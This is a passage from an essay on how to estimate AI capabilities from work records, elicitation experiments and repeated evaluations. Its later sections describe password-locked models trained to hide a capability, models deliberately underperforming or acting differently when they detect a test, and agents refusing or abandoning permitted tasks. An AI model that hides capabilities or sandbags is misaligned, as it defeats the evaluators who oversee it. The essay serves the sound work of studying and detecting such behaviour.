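Other evidence suggests that both studies overestimate the savings. Several METR staff members estimated their own speedup for a few days, and every answer was below Deng's central estimate. People have also overestimated their own speedup in the past. Thomas Kwa, also of METR, recalls a 2025 trial in which open-source developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Anthropic also notes that randomised trials have usually found smaller savings than its own study did, ranging from 56% to below zero, though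 often with older models.

### Measuring output or success instead

The research organisation Epoch AI adapted Deng's method to the public code of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Three models estimated how long an engineer would need, unaided, for each of 7,524 pull requests accepted between April 2025 and June 2026, and Epoch used the median of the three estimates. It then added up the hours for each of 41 core contributors on each day they worked. In the second quarter of 2026, 8.2% of these contributor-days represented at least 24 hours of unaided work, which no engineer could do in a day.

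Epoch compares this with 2.0% a year earlier, but that figure is based on only two days out of 101. The second half of 2025 is a more reliable baseline, with about nine such days out of 1,000, and makes the rise look steeper. The size of these shares is less certain than the fact that they rose. The three judges agreed almost perfectly on which pull requests were larger, but the highest estimate was typically 2.5 times the lowest, so the number of days above a fixed threshold depends heavily on the judge. Epoch also divided each pull request's hours evenly among the days on which its author saved changes, so a week of work saved only on Friday would be counted as one day's output.

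Epoch treats its figures as an upper bound on time saved and warns that METR's check does not apply to them, because its judges saw code changes instead of transcripts. The study also did not measure how long anyone worked or how much of the code AI wrote.

Success is a more direct measure of capability than speed. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified each transcript by whether the user had achieved the goal fully, partly or not at all. To count as a "verified success", a session also needed at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved work that matched the task, or explicit confirmation from the user.

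The success rate depends heavily on which of these measures is used. Among users whom the classifier rated as intermediate or better at the task, 91% to 92% of sessions were at least partly successful, but only 28% to 33% were verified successes. Some of the difference comes from sessions that didn't finish the task, and some from sessions that succeeded but left no evidence of it. Managers had the highest verified success rate of any large occupation, and Anthropic suggests they may just be more likely to tell Claude when they have what they wanted.

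### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* applied this kind of rating to the company's own research. The resulting R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the work of building AI is done at each level of automation. The levels come from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which lists more than sixty tasks in AI research and is modelled on O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations.

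| Level | Role of AI in the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Marginal: occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing |
| 2 | Assists: speeds up parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates: does large pieces under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces together |
| 4 | Leads: completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
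| 5 | Autonomous: completes the task with little or no human involvement |

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic built an index from internal work records, including Slack messages, and placed more than 90% of the work at the collaborating or leading level and none at the autonomous level. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. The share of work that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

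The levels describe who did what, so the index measures delegation, which depends on trust, tools and company policy as well as capability. Staff may keep a task Claude would do well, or hand over one it does badly. The step from "close direction" to supervision is also hard to judge from a Slack thread. If researchers wrote shorter instructions as they got used to agents, a rater might move their tasks from level 3 to level 4 even if Claude had done no more than before. Epoch AI calls its own ratings on this scale "quite subjective".

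An outside check would need a complete list of the work, including failed and abandoned projects, and a stated rule for weighting large projects against small ones. Outside raters could then score a random sample from both months without knowing the dates. The raters should include people who understand the research and models from other developers, and the evaluators should report how often the raters disagree about levels 3 and 4. Interviews with staff would help show how much of their work went unrecorded and whether anyone used the results. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that the field has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is a risk.

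Estimating capability this way also requires access to the records. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessors.

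This would help, but it wouldn't necessarily let anyone else check the result. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had extensive access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. They could still publish their main conclusions about risk. They also report that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even evaluators with full access may not be able to tell how fast the work is going.

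### Users choose tasks they expect to succeed

People mostly give a model tasks they think it can do, so success rates from work records may barely distinguish a weak model from a strong one. If users judge both models accurately, they will give the weak one easy tasks and the strong one hard tasks, and both will succeed most of the time.

Randomised trials would avoid this problem if people cooperated. In a trial that began in August 2025, METR (2026) had developers submit tasks, then decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others refused to take part. One developer finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI.

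Selection biased the two METR results in opposite directions. Transcripts leave out the tasks that people do without AI, which tends to inflate the apparent gain, while the trial lost tasks where people expected AI to help most, which tends to shrink it. The ten developers who returned from the earlier trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), a speedup factor of 1.2. The true gain from coding agents in early 2026 was probably between that figure and the factors in Deng's study, though the two studies covered different people and tasks.

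An evaluator could reduce the problem by starting from a team's list of planned work, made before anyone decided which tasks to give to the model. The evaluator could then at least see which tasks nobody gave to the model.

### Work that people would not otherwise have done

When a task takes less effort, people do more of it, including work they would never have done by hand. In a survey of 132 engineers and researchers by Anthropic (2025), staff said that 27% of their Claude-assisted work was of this kind, a figure METR cites. In Deng's sample, one person classed three and a half of eight pull requests this way, and these made up about 47% of the estimated unaided time. METR staff call such luxuries "Cadillac tasks", and the judge estimates their unaided time as if somebody had needed them.

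Kwa shows how much this could matter for a whole company. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. In the simplest of Kwa's models, if output of code rises by a factor *M* and researchers used to spend a share β of their time on coding, their total output rises by

*U* = *M*^β

With *M* = 8 and β = 0.5, researchers get about 2.8 times as much done. But AI may write more lines of code to do the same thing. Kwa's rough central estimate from METR's earlier trial is 1.83 times as many, which would reduce *M* to 4.4 and *U* to about 2.1. Barely useful code, such as a diagram of a project's dependencies that nobody would have drawn by hand, would reduce *U* further. Kwa still thinks *U* is probably above 2, though he says others at METR disagree.

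These objections weaken claims about productivity much more than claims about capability, because a model that builds an unnecessary tool has still shown that it can build it. An evaluator measuring capability should keep such tasks in the sample, regardless of their value.

### Human help

A bigger obstacle to estimating a model's capability is that users do part of the work. In the sessions Anthropic studied, users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do and what would count as finished) and about 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change and what code to write). Success in these sessions is therefore much stronger evidence that the model can carry out a plan than that it can make one.

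In the same study, 15% of sessions with apparent novices were verified successes, about half the rate for intermediate and expert users. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, subject, estimated value and month, so the gap isn't simply due to experts choosing different kinds of task. But Claude rated both the user's expertise and the outcome from the same transcript. A user may look more expert when a session goes smoothly, which would exaggerate the gap.

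Selecting sessions with few human messages is a partial solution. In METR's transcripts for the person with the highest factor, the most extreme session had only two human messages. The user asked the agent to assess 23 software tools against a specification, which the judge estimated would have taken a person 785 minutes. Because the agent did so much work with so little steering, an evaluator who checked the 23 assessments would have good evidence of capability. In other sessions with very high factors, the agent carried out plans that somebody had already written, so a short conversation doesn't always mean that the model had little help.

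### Missing failures

Work records miss failures in several ways. A user may give up and do the task by hand, or open a new session and try again. A reviewer may find a mistake a month later, and nobody connects it with the log. Epoch AI's data contain no rejected work because the judges saw only pull requests that the project had accepted. Anthropic couldn't observe whether anyone used the code after a session ended.

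Accounting for failures can change an estimate a great deal. Anthropic's conversation study had projected that AI could raise American labour productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points a year. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that the company halved this forecast after analysing how often Claude failed in real use. In its January 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic found that Claude succeeded less often on tasks that take humans longer. Leaving out failures would therefore distort estimates most for long tasks, to which the judge assigns the most hours.

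### A change in the task mix

Users change what they ask for as models improve, and this can change an average even when performance on each kind of task stays the same. In an invented example, a team gives a model 100 tasks in January and 100 in June, and spends an hour on each task. The credited time is the average unaided time per task, with failures counted as zero.

| Kind of task | Credited time per task | Success rate | Tasks in January | Tasks in June |
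|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs | 2 hours | 90% | 80 | 40 |
| Building features | 10 hours | 60% | 20 | 60 |
| All tasks, January | 3.6 hours | 84% | 100 | – |
| All tasks, June | 6.8 hours | 72% | – | 100 |

The time-savings factor rises from 3.6 to 6.8 and the success rate falls from 84% to 72%, although the model is exactly as good at each kind of task as before. Someone would conclude that the model had improved greatly if they tracked only time savings, or that it had got worse if they tracked only success.

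The mix of tasks in real work can change within months. Over the seven months that Anthropic studied, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20%. The estimated value of the average session, based on freelance prices, rose by 27%, but the value of building, operating and fixing tasks rose by 43%, 34% and 32% respectively. The overall rise may have been smaller because other kinds of work gained less, or because the mix shifted towards cheaper work, which could have hidden some of the growth.

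The usual remedy is to calculate results for each kind of task and combine them with fixed weights, as statisticians do when they compare death rates between populations of different ages. With January's weights, the invented team's factor is 3.6 in both months. This works only if the categories are narrow enough. "Building features" can mean a button in January and a payment system in June, so the value of building tasks may have risen because users attempted larger projects.

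A stricter remedy is to save the state of a project when a user makes a request, then give a later model the same request from that saved state. This removes changes in the mix of requests, along with most of the human help that followed the original request. It also turns the work record into a test, though the task is still one that somebody needed done.

### What tests miss

Benchmark designers choose tasks that they can describe fully and grade automatically, but much real work has vague goals, old code and requirements that change halfway through. Deng argues that transcripts of real work can reveal failures that curated tests miss. Transcripts also show where people take over from the model, which a test without a user can't show. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes a similar case for internal evidence, because public benchmarks don't show how much AI is speeding up AI development.

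Work records may also help measure capability on tasks longer than existing tests cover. According to the same Anthropic essay, METR could say only that the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, because the model was near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. Users already attempt tasks of that length and longer, so nobody has to pay a test designer to create them.

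Work records can also show that a model produced correct work with little help on a task it is unlikely to have memorised. For example, a model might add a feature to a private codebase after a short request, and the result might pass tests that the team had already written. To estimate how often the model would succeed, an evaluator would also need to know which requests failed and how the model would do on tasks that nobody gave it.

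## Measuring what elicitation adds

Free text, solved tests and work records show what a model did under the conditions it happened to be in. To measure the elicitation gap, an evaluator has to improve those conditions and see how far performance rises above the default.

### Why default performance falls short

METR's (2024) guidelines for testing agents list dozens of ways an agent can fail a task for reasons unrelated to ability. It may refuse, do half the task and suggest that somebody else finish it, or wait for approval from a user who doesn't exist. It may submit its answer unchecked with most of its budget unused. The software around the model can also cause failures, for instance by cutting off the end of the instructions.

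METR calls a failure spurious if a small amount of training or a bug fix removes it and the same fix works on almost any other task. A real failure, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, has no obvious fix. METR also recognises tradeoffs, where a fix for one task would cause problems on others. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of budget on a long task, but telling it to hurry could cause mistakes on other tasks.

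METR distinguishes spurious behavioural failures from real ones by asking whether an attentive person with no special knowledge could spot and correct the failure, and whether it keeps recurring in the same direction. Always underestimating how hard tasks are is a bad habit and so counts as spurious, but an agent that misjudges its budget in both directions probably lacks a skill.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say that a model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across representative inputs, and possesses the capability if it would do so under some reasonable prompt. A prompt that effectively supplies the capability is unreasonable and doesn't count as elicitation. Asking a model to imitate a professional translator is a reasonable way to test whether it can translate French words, but pasting in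 a French–English dictionary isn't. This definition of possessing a capability deliberately leaves out capabilities that only further training would bring out, so an evaluator worried about people with access to the model's weights needs a broader one.

### Adding one thing at a time

The basic experiment is to keep the tasks and scoring fixed, record the model's default performance, and then add instructions, worked examples, tools, repeated attempts and further training. These additions are ordered roughly from changes any user could make to changes that need money and access to the weights.

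A second METR report describes an experiment of this kind on GPT-4, with 195 tasks ranging from programming puzzles to server repairs. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, at least ten times what METR thought an efficient solution needed, and success rates had levelled off by that point. A shortage of tokens therefore can't explain the differences between agents.

With a simple agent program and a short demonstration in the prompt, the base model solved 5% of the tasks (±2 points). After OpenAI's further training, the model solved 30% (±6 points) with essentially the same program. METR then added OpenAI's chat format, a larger set of tools with revised prompts, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, that chose the best of eight possible actions at every step. Together these additions raised the success rate to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

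METR concludes that evaluators should train a model to follow instructions and act as a basic agent before testing it, and suggests more tentatively that dramatic gains are hard to find after that. However, METR spent only a day or two on the base model's prompt, so the base model's 5% is probably too low. METR could also train the model only through OpenAI's public interface, so the last 8 points may understate what someone with the weights could add. With the same model, two popular open-source agents did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one, which shows that extra software can easily reduce performance.

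The order of the additions affects how much credit each one gets. Suppose a model solves 20% of tasks by default, 25% with a tool for running code, 22% with an instruction to check its answers, and 45% with both, because it can now run the checks. The tool adds 5 points if it comes first and 23 if it comes second. An evaluator with enough resources should test each addition alone, then test the complete set-up with each one removed. METR's second addition also combined new tools with new prompts, so a gain at that step couldn't have been credited to either one alone.

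The evaluator should report the resources used for every gain, including tokens, money, staff time and training examples. METR's agents with the second model, for instance, used about twice as many tokens for the same number of steps. *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements* describes a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which a developer would have to multiply training compute to get the same improvement. If a tool raises a model from 40% to 50%, and a similar model needs eight times the training compute to reach 50% without the tool, the gain is 8. Calculating it requires a series of models that differ in little except training compute, and few outside evaluators have such a series.

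*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that elicitation can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by five to twenty. The institute's researchers choose a baseline and a type of analysis, run a pilot, keep test material out of development, and report the techniques that failed as well as those that worked. They also consider who might use the model, because the size of the elicitation gap depends on the user. A novice criminal may get little more than default performance, while a well-funded group could build elaborate software around the same model.

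### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The gap can be large even for a leading model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, and its scores measure how efficiently a model plays compared with a human. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness (the program that connects a model to the games) and 99.9% with another. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, published both scores on the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

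In the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so the model can continue it.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
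| Max | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% for $37,317 | 98.4% for $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 | 61.5 |

The two famous scores come from different effort levels. The harness changed the score by about 36 points at maximum effort and by 80 points at low effort. At maximum effort, the better result also cost a third less. More reasoning didn't always help, since Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little when using the Standard harness.

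Retained reasoning and compaction give the model no information about the games, so the higher scores are fair evidence of what Astra can do. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness for a different purpose, which is to compare models from different developers under the same minimal conditions, under which it believes a future general intelligence should be able to succeed. Many press reports confused the two purposes by comparing Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, The Next Web admits making the same comparison and gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the like-for-like one.

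OpenAI had already complained about the harness in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every move and had to work out the game again. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and enabled compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. These are a developer's figures for its own model, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra also show a gain. The gain was 25 points for Sol and at least 36 for Astra, though on different sets of games, so an evaluator can't measure the gain on one model and add it to another's score.

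A developer's own agent software doesn't always help. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's general-purpose agent programs with the ones Anthropic and OpenAI sell. It measured the time horizon of each combination of model and program, then resampled the results to see how often the commercial program gave the longer one. Claude Code did so for Claude Opus 4.5 in 50.7% of the resamples, which is effectively a tie, and Codex did so for GPT-5 in 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

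METR's explanation is that these products are designed for working with a user. For example, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more if the user wanted, though there was no user. Another possible reason is that METR's programs had no defect as serious as a lost memory, so there was less to repair. METR's early results suggest that Opus 4.5 does better with one of METR's two programs and GPT-5 with the other, so it is worth trying several programs.

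### What academic papers leave out

Readers can allow for elicitation only if researchers report it. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers from 2022 to early 2026 that evaluate language models. Of the papers on reasoning models whose full text they could check, only 21.2% report whether reasoning was on. Among abstracts, the figure is 2.2%. Yet they estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general. A reader may therefore conclude that AI fails at diagnosis when the study showed only that a small model failed without reasoning, tools or web search.

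The audit also compares the models in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap grew by about 4 points a year. The size of the gap is uncertain because Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the test dates for most papers, which don't report them. In the 746 papers that give a date and test a model with a known score, the median gap was 3.52 points.

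A gap of this kind comes from the choice of model, and better prompts wouldn't necessarily close it. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how the two problems could combine by multiplying the losses from several weak settings, which gives about 12% of the best available performance. This figure isn't a measurement, because the calculation treats the losses as independent and four of its factors also change the model. They didn't rerun any of the studies, and they say they can't tell which conclusions would change. Their more useful contribution is a 13-item checklist for reporting the model version and settings.

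### Testing elicitation on models with a hidden capability

An evaluator who tries five techniques and sees no improvement can't tell whether the model lacks the capability or the techniques are poor. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by building models whose hidden capability they knew. They trained each model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Then they tried to recover the good answers without the password. The score with the password shows how much there is to recover.

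For tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single letter carries so little information. The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the number. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained on answers from a weaker model, the trained model outperformed the weaker one but often stayed far below its performance with the password, however many answers they used. This is a problem for evaluators of very strong models, who may have nobody able to write good demonstrations.

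An evaluator who can recognise good answers but not produce them can use reinforcement learning instead. The model produces attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming, where the imitated weak model was sometimes right. It worked less well in mathematics, because the weak model was so rarely right that there were few correct attempts to reward. When the locked model had learned to produce random tokens, reinforcement learning recovered nothing.

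These models are probably easier to unlock than a model with a naturally hidden capability, because the researchers had just trained them to perform the task well and a password is a simple switch. In a small artificial task, models that learned the lock from the beginning of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learned it afterwards, though the amounts were still small.

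A later study, *The Elicitation Game* (2025), also trained models to hide a known capability and compared several ways to recover it. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked best, and prompting had mixed success. Activation steering, which alters a model's internal signals while it runs, did poorly. Both studies give evaluators reason to distrust a negative result from prompting alone. METR's guidelines suggest running an entire evaluation on a password-locked model to check that the lock doesn't lower the final score. This is a good test of the evaluators as well as their techniques, especially if they don't know which model has the lock.

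### Revealing a capability or creating one

Further training is the most effective kind of elicitation, but it is also how models acquire capabilities. If a model solves a problem only after training, the evaluator may have revealed an ability it already had or taught it a new one. Researchers disagree about this mostly for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which is the usual way to make reasoning models.

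The argument that training reveals existing ability starts from the fact that reinforcement learning can reward a correct answer only if the model produces one. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a formal version of this argument, in which such methods make no progress if the base model never answers correctly. Experimental results often fit the argument. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) recounts that base models catch up with their trained versions when both get many attempts per problem and one success is enough.

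*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. In 64 attempts per problem, the untrained model solved all 29 at least once, and 23.5% of individual attempts were correct. Training had made the model reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. A much longer run of 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, which the study counts as a modest real improvement in reasoning.

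*KARL* (2026), by contrast, infers that training taught a search agent to solve problems that its base model, GLM 4.5 Air, could not. The trained agent's best result from two attempts was better, on average, than the untrained model's best from sixteen. The inference is too strong, because sixteen attempts are few and an average doesn't show which problems each model solved. Comparisons that use many attempts can also mislead, in either direction. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) points out that base models tend to write longer, less disciplined reasoning, so a tight token limit cuts off more of their answers and can create or hide the point at which they catch up with trained models.

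*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* argues that training can create abilities rather than only reveal them. By improving individual steps that the model already performs sometimes, training can build a chain of reasoning that was absent before. Suppose a problem needs ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in a thousand attempts. If training on easier problems raises each step to 90%, the model succeeds 35% of the time. From these same numbers, someone who counts one success in a thousand as having the ability will say that training revealed it, while someone who requires dependable success will say that training created it.

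Researchers disagree less about cases where information comes from outside the model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) used a teacher to guide the model on a few problems it always failed, so that it sometimes succeeded and reinforcement learning had something to reward. This improved success within 256 attempts more consistently than ordinary reinforcement learning did. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning can help create capabilities, but attributes this to the search, interaction or new information that accompanies it. This distinction is sensible for evaluators, who usually know what information went into the training.

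### Telling the two apart

The first check is to sample the untrained model many times, with a generous token limit, and read the successful attempts to make sure the reasoning is sound. If it never succeeds, the evaluator can look at how much data the training needed. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure of how much useful information a model absorbs from its training examples:

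EDL = Σ (ℓ_i − L)

Here ℓ_i is the model's error on example i just before training on it, and L is the finished model's average error on new examples. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the right answer, so the result is in bits if the logarithm is base 2.

Suppose two models start by guessing on four-option questions, an error of 2 bits, and end at 0.2 bits, which means giving the right option a probability of 87%. The first stays at 2 bits for ten examples and then drops to 0.2, so it absorbs 10 × 1.8 = 18 bits. The second improves steadily over 1,000 examples, averaging 0.9 bits above its final error, so it absorbs 900 bits. Their scores before and after are the same, but the first model seems to have had the capability already, while the second seems to have learned it from the examples.

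But a small number doesn't prove that the capability was latent. Donoway and colleagues use simple artificial cases to show that one example can determine much of the underlying rule. If a model lacks only a convention, such as which of two codes means "safe", it can learn it from a single example. The measure also depends on the training method, since a model trained with a badly chosen one learns slowly even when it already has the capability.

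Transfer to unseen kinds of task is stronger evidence that the model already had the capability. Greenblatt and colleagues locked one model in both programming and mathematics, and found that training it on demonstrations from one subject could unlock the other. Programming demonstrations don't contain the mathematics that the model then does correctly, so it must have known the mathematics already. However, training on a subject that had never been locked did little to unlock the others, so a failure to transfer is weak evidence that the capability was absent.

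An evaluator can also use training data from which the model couldn't have learned the skill. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that training without human labels can match or exceed training with them across a variety of tasks. Since nobody supplied correct answers, most of the improvement presumably came from abilities the model already had. A useful control would be to give the same training to a model known to lack the capability. If it improves just as much, both models probably learned the skill from the data.

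Whether training revealed or created a capability matters most for estimating who could obtain it. Donoway and colleagues note that people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent capability, whereas teaching a new one takes more information and the resources required are easier to predict. To help estimate who could obtain a capability, an evaluator can report how much data and training the model needed, for example that it reached 60% after 50 examples and an hour of training. This is useful even when the evaluator can't tell what the model knew beforehand.

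### Deliberate underperformance and awareness of testing

A model may behave differently if its input looks like a test. Unprompted outputs could avoid this problem, especially work records, because their tasks are real. Near-unconstrained text is less certain to avoid it, because a prompt of just the word "Actually," doesn't look much like ordinary use. Elicitation may make the problem worse, since the more an evaluator adds to the input, the more the input may look like a test.

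An evaluator can't tell from unprompted outputs whether a model is holding back. A password-locked model performs its task badly whenever the password is missing, no matter who is asking, so a million of its default answers would only give a precise estimate of the weak behaviour. A model could also hold back only on certain subjects, and its outputs on other subjects would not reveal this. Active elicitation, especially training on good demonstrations, is a better protection, but its success on artificial locks doesn't guarantee success against a model that hides a capability in a more complicated way.

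### When to stop eliciting

An evaluator can always try another prompt, so they need a stopping rule before starting. METR's guidelines divide the tasks into a development set, for improving the agent, and a test set, for the final score. Evaluators work on the development set until they have fixed all the spurious failures and dealt with every major kind of remaining failure, or at least the five most important kinds if new ones keep appearing. On the test set, they may still correct spurious failures, but real ones count against the model.

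METR presented these rules as informed guesses that it had not yet tried in a full evaluation. One rule needs particular care because it allows evaluators to count a run with a spurious failure, such as a refusal, as a success. An agent that refuses a task might have failed at it anyway. It is safer to fix the problem and rerun the task. Where that is impossible, the report should give the score both with and without these runs counted as successes.

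The five-failure rule also says nothing about effort. A practical version would add a budget that matches the people the evaluator is worried about, including their money, time, skill and access to the weights. The evaluator could then stop when:

- no known spurious failure remains on the development tasks;
- the last few serious attempts to improve the agent, including at least one that used further training if those people could train the model, produced gains too small to distinguish from chance;
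- the same procedure recovers most of the hidden performance of a password-locked model.

If the budget runs out first, the evaluator should report that performance was still rising and treat the score as a lower bound. If all the conditions hold, the evaluator runs the agent on the test tasks once. A test score far below the development score suggests that the evaluator has fitted the agent to the development tasks, and METR recommends checking whether a less specialised agent does better.

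METR also asks the evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically. They don't have to rule out that another team could try a hundred strategies and find one that works. Ideally, a second team tests the declaration by trying to improve performance itself.

A good score supports the claim that the model can do these tasks under the stated conditions and at the stated cost. A poor score after thorough elicitation supports only a claim about that particular effort, such as "three engineers with access to the weights could not get this model above 10% on these tasks in four weeks". The model may still be able to do the tasks, so the estimate needs revising whenever someone finds a better elicitation method.

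## Allowing for variation between samples, prompts and scoring rules

If a model scores 10% on a set of tasks, a second run with the same set-up might score 8% or 12%. New tasks, a reworded instruction or a different judge could change the score more. Collecting more outputs can reduce some of this variation but doesn't affect the rest.

### Where the variation comes from

Generalisability theory, a method from educational measurement, divides the variation in a set of scores by source. To apply it, the evaluator has every model attempt every task more than once, under several wordings, and has several judges mark every answer. Some of the variation comes from differences between the models, which is what the evaluator wants to measure. The rest comes from tasks, wordings, judges, chance differences between runs, and interactions between sources, such as a judge being generous to one model.

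Leaving out the interactions, the variance of one model's average score is

T/n_t + W/n_w + J/n_j + R/(n_t × n_w × n_j × n_r)

Here T, W, J and R are the variances due to tasks, wordings, judges and runs. The n's are the numbers of tasks, wordings, judges, and runs per combination of the three. Using 1,000 tasks makes the first term very small, but with only one wording and one judge, W and J are not reduced.

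*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applies a fuller version of this formula to AI benchmarks. On the safety benchmark AILuminate, where three language models judged 141 answers, differences involving the judges caused 73% of the uncertainty in the average score. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs no judge, the choice of questions caused about 80% and the wording 2.7%. More judges would help most on AILuminate and more questions on MMLU, so Messing recommends a small pilot study before the main one.

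If an interval leaves out variation between judges and wordings, it becomes less trustworthy as the data grow, because it narrows around the result for one judge and one wording, which may be far from the average over all of them. Messing simulated this with comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two answers. With samples of 2,000 comparisons, 95% intervals based on one judge and one wording contained the average over all judges and wordings only 78% of the time. An evaluator who only wants the result for that judge and wording can still use the narrow interval.

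A judge who marks every model too low spoils a claim about one model's level, but not a comparison between models. Comparisons suffer when judges favour particular models. If V is the variance between models and F the variance from such favouritism, then with one judge and unlimited tasks, reliability can't exceed

V/(V + F)

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, estimated this ceiling from 350,000 judgments. For ratings of MT-Bench answers, it was 0.60 with nine judges, one of them deliberately weak, and just under 0.80 with six current judges. Reaching 0.8, a common standard, took five of the current judges. Across four sets of questions, the smallest detectable difference between models ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points on a 0-to-5 scale, while the median of 60 published improvements was 0.28.

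When the judges compared two answers instead of rating one, the ceiling rose to 0.986, so one judge was enough. This supports pairwise judging for solved-test transcripts, but only in terms of reliability. If all judges favor markdown, the formula counts the resulting advantage as a real difference between models.

Anand also found that stored answers can hide variation between runs. The service that passed requests to the models at first returned an identical stored copy for 99.8% of the repeated requests. An evaluator who missed this would have concluded that the judges were perfectly consistent.

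### Repeated runs of agents

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve agent set-ups ten times each on the 500 software issues in SWE-bench Verified. The share of issues resolved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten identical runs, depending on the set-up. They estimate that detecting a 2-point difference between agents typically takes nine runs of each, and that detecting a 1-point difference takes 36.

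Setting the temperature to 0 didn't remove the variation, because rounding errors and the way servers batch requests can still change a token. In one example, two runs at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens, then phrased the next step slightly differently. One searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and fixed the issue.

More runs can't make up for too few tasks. One of the twelve set-ups resolved 34.4% of issues on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. If the 500 issues are a random sample of a larger population, a single run's score has a standard error of about 2.1 points, and about half of its variance comes from the choice of issues. Averaging ten runs would reduce the standard error to 1.6 points, and averaging unlimited runs would reduce it only to 1.5.

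Lowering the temperature to get steadier scores can increase the variance between questions, which repeated sampling can't reduce. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature 0, the model always answers a question correctly if its chance was above one half and always incorrectly otherwise, so the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4.

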